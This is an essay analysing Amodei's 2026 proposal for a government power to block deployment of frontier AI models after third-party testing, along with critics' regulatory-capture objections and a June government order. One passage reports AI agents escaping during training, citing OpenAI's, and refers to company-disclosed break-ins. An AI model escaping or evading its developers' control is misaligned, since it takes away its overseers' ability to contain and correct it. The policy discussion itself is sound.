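On 10 June 2026, two days before the order against his company's models, Amodei proposed a legal power that would avoid some of the problems in these cases. Third parties would have to test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the testers found unacceptable risks, the government could "block or deter deployment". It could use this power only against those four dangers, and the law would have to guard against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

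Amodei's model for regulation is the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. He previously favoured transparency rules alone, because detailed requirements written too early might have missed the real risks. He now thinks the dangers are clear enough for binding rules. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that his main example was Anthropic's own Mythos.

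The most common criticism of letting the government block dangerous AI is that Anthropic would benefit. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted on the day of the proposal that people would accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance. Sacks has repeatedly called Amodei's strategy "regulatory capture", according to Fortune (2026). The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that the blocking power would restrict open-source models, and compares regulatory capture to drug companies designing an approval process too expensive for any generic drug to get through.

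This concern is reasonable, because a large company can absorb the cost of testing more easily than a small one. The compute threshold would exempt most small developers, but not those that release very large models for anyone to download. Those developers can't withdraw a model once people have copies, so there is a safety reason to test their models before release. Anthropic's interest in the outcome is a reason to examine the threshold and the tests closely, but it doesn't show that the proposal is wrong.

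A more serious weakness is that blocking deployment wouldn't stop training or internal use. Testing for loss of control before release would come too late for agents that escape during training, as OpenAI's did. Amodei accepts that governments may need tougher measures if AI comes to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, but he doesn't think they should adopt them yet. He has some reason to be cautious about writing rules too early, but the break-ins that companies disclosed in July, after he wrote, make it harder to justify waiting to regulate training and internal use.

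The June order then showed how a government might use a blocking power without the safeguards Amodei wanted. Rozenshtein called it a "standardless export letter" and urged Congress to set standards and a process. Hoefer pointed out that the government's testers could already evaluate frontier models, but that there was no published rule for which findings should lead to which restrictions. He also doubted that agencies had the expertise to judge whether a model gave an adversary anything new. Amodei's third-party testers might help with that, but somebody would still have to decide how much risk is unacceptable. AI regulators have nothing comparable to the decades of crash and flight records that aircraft regulators can use for such decisions.

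Sacks has also mocked the proposal as a DMV for AI, according to Fortune. California's DMV is a better example than his joke implies, because its newer powers let it restrict Waymo without stopping the whole service. Amodei's phrase "block or deter" could include similar partial measures, such as limiting a model to vetted users, but he doesn't say in his essay when regulators should prefer them.
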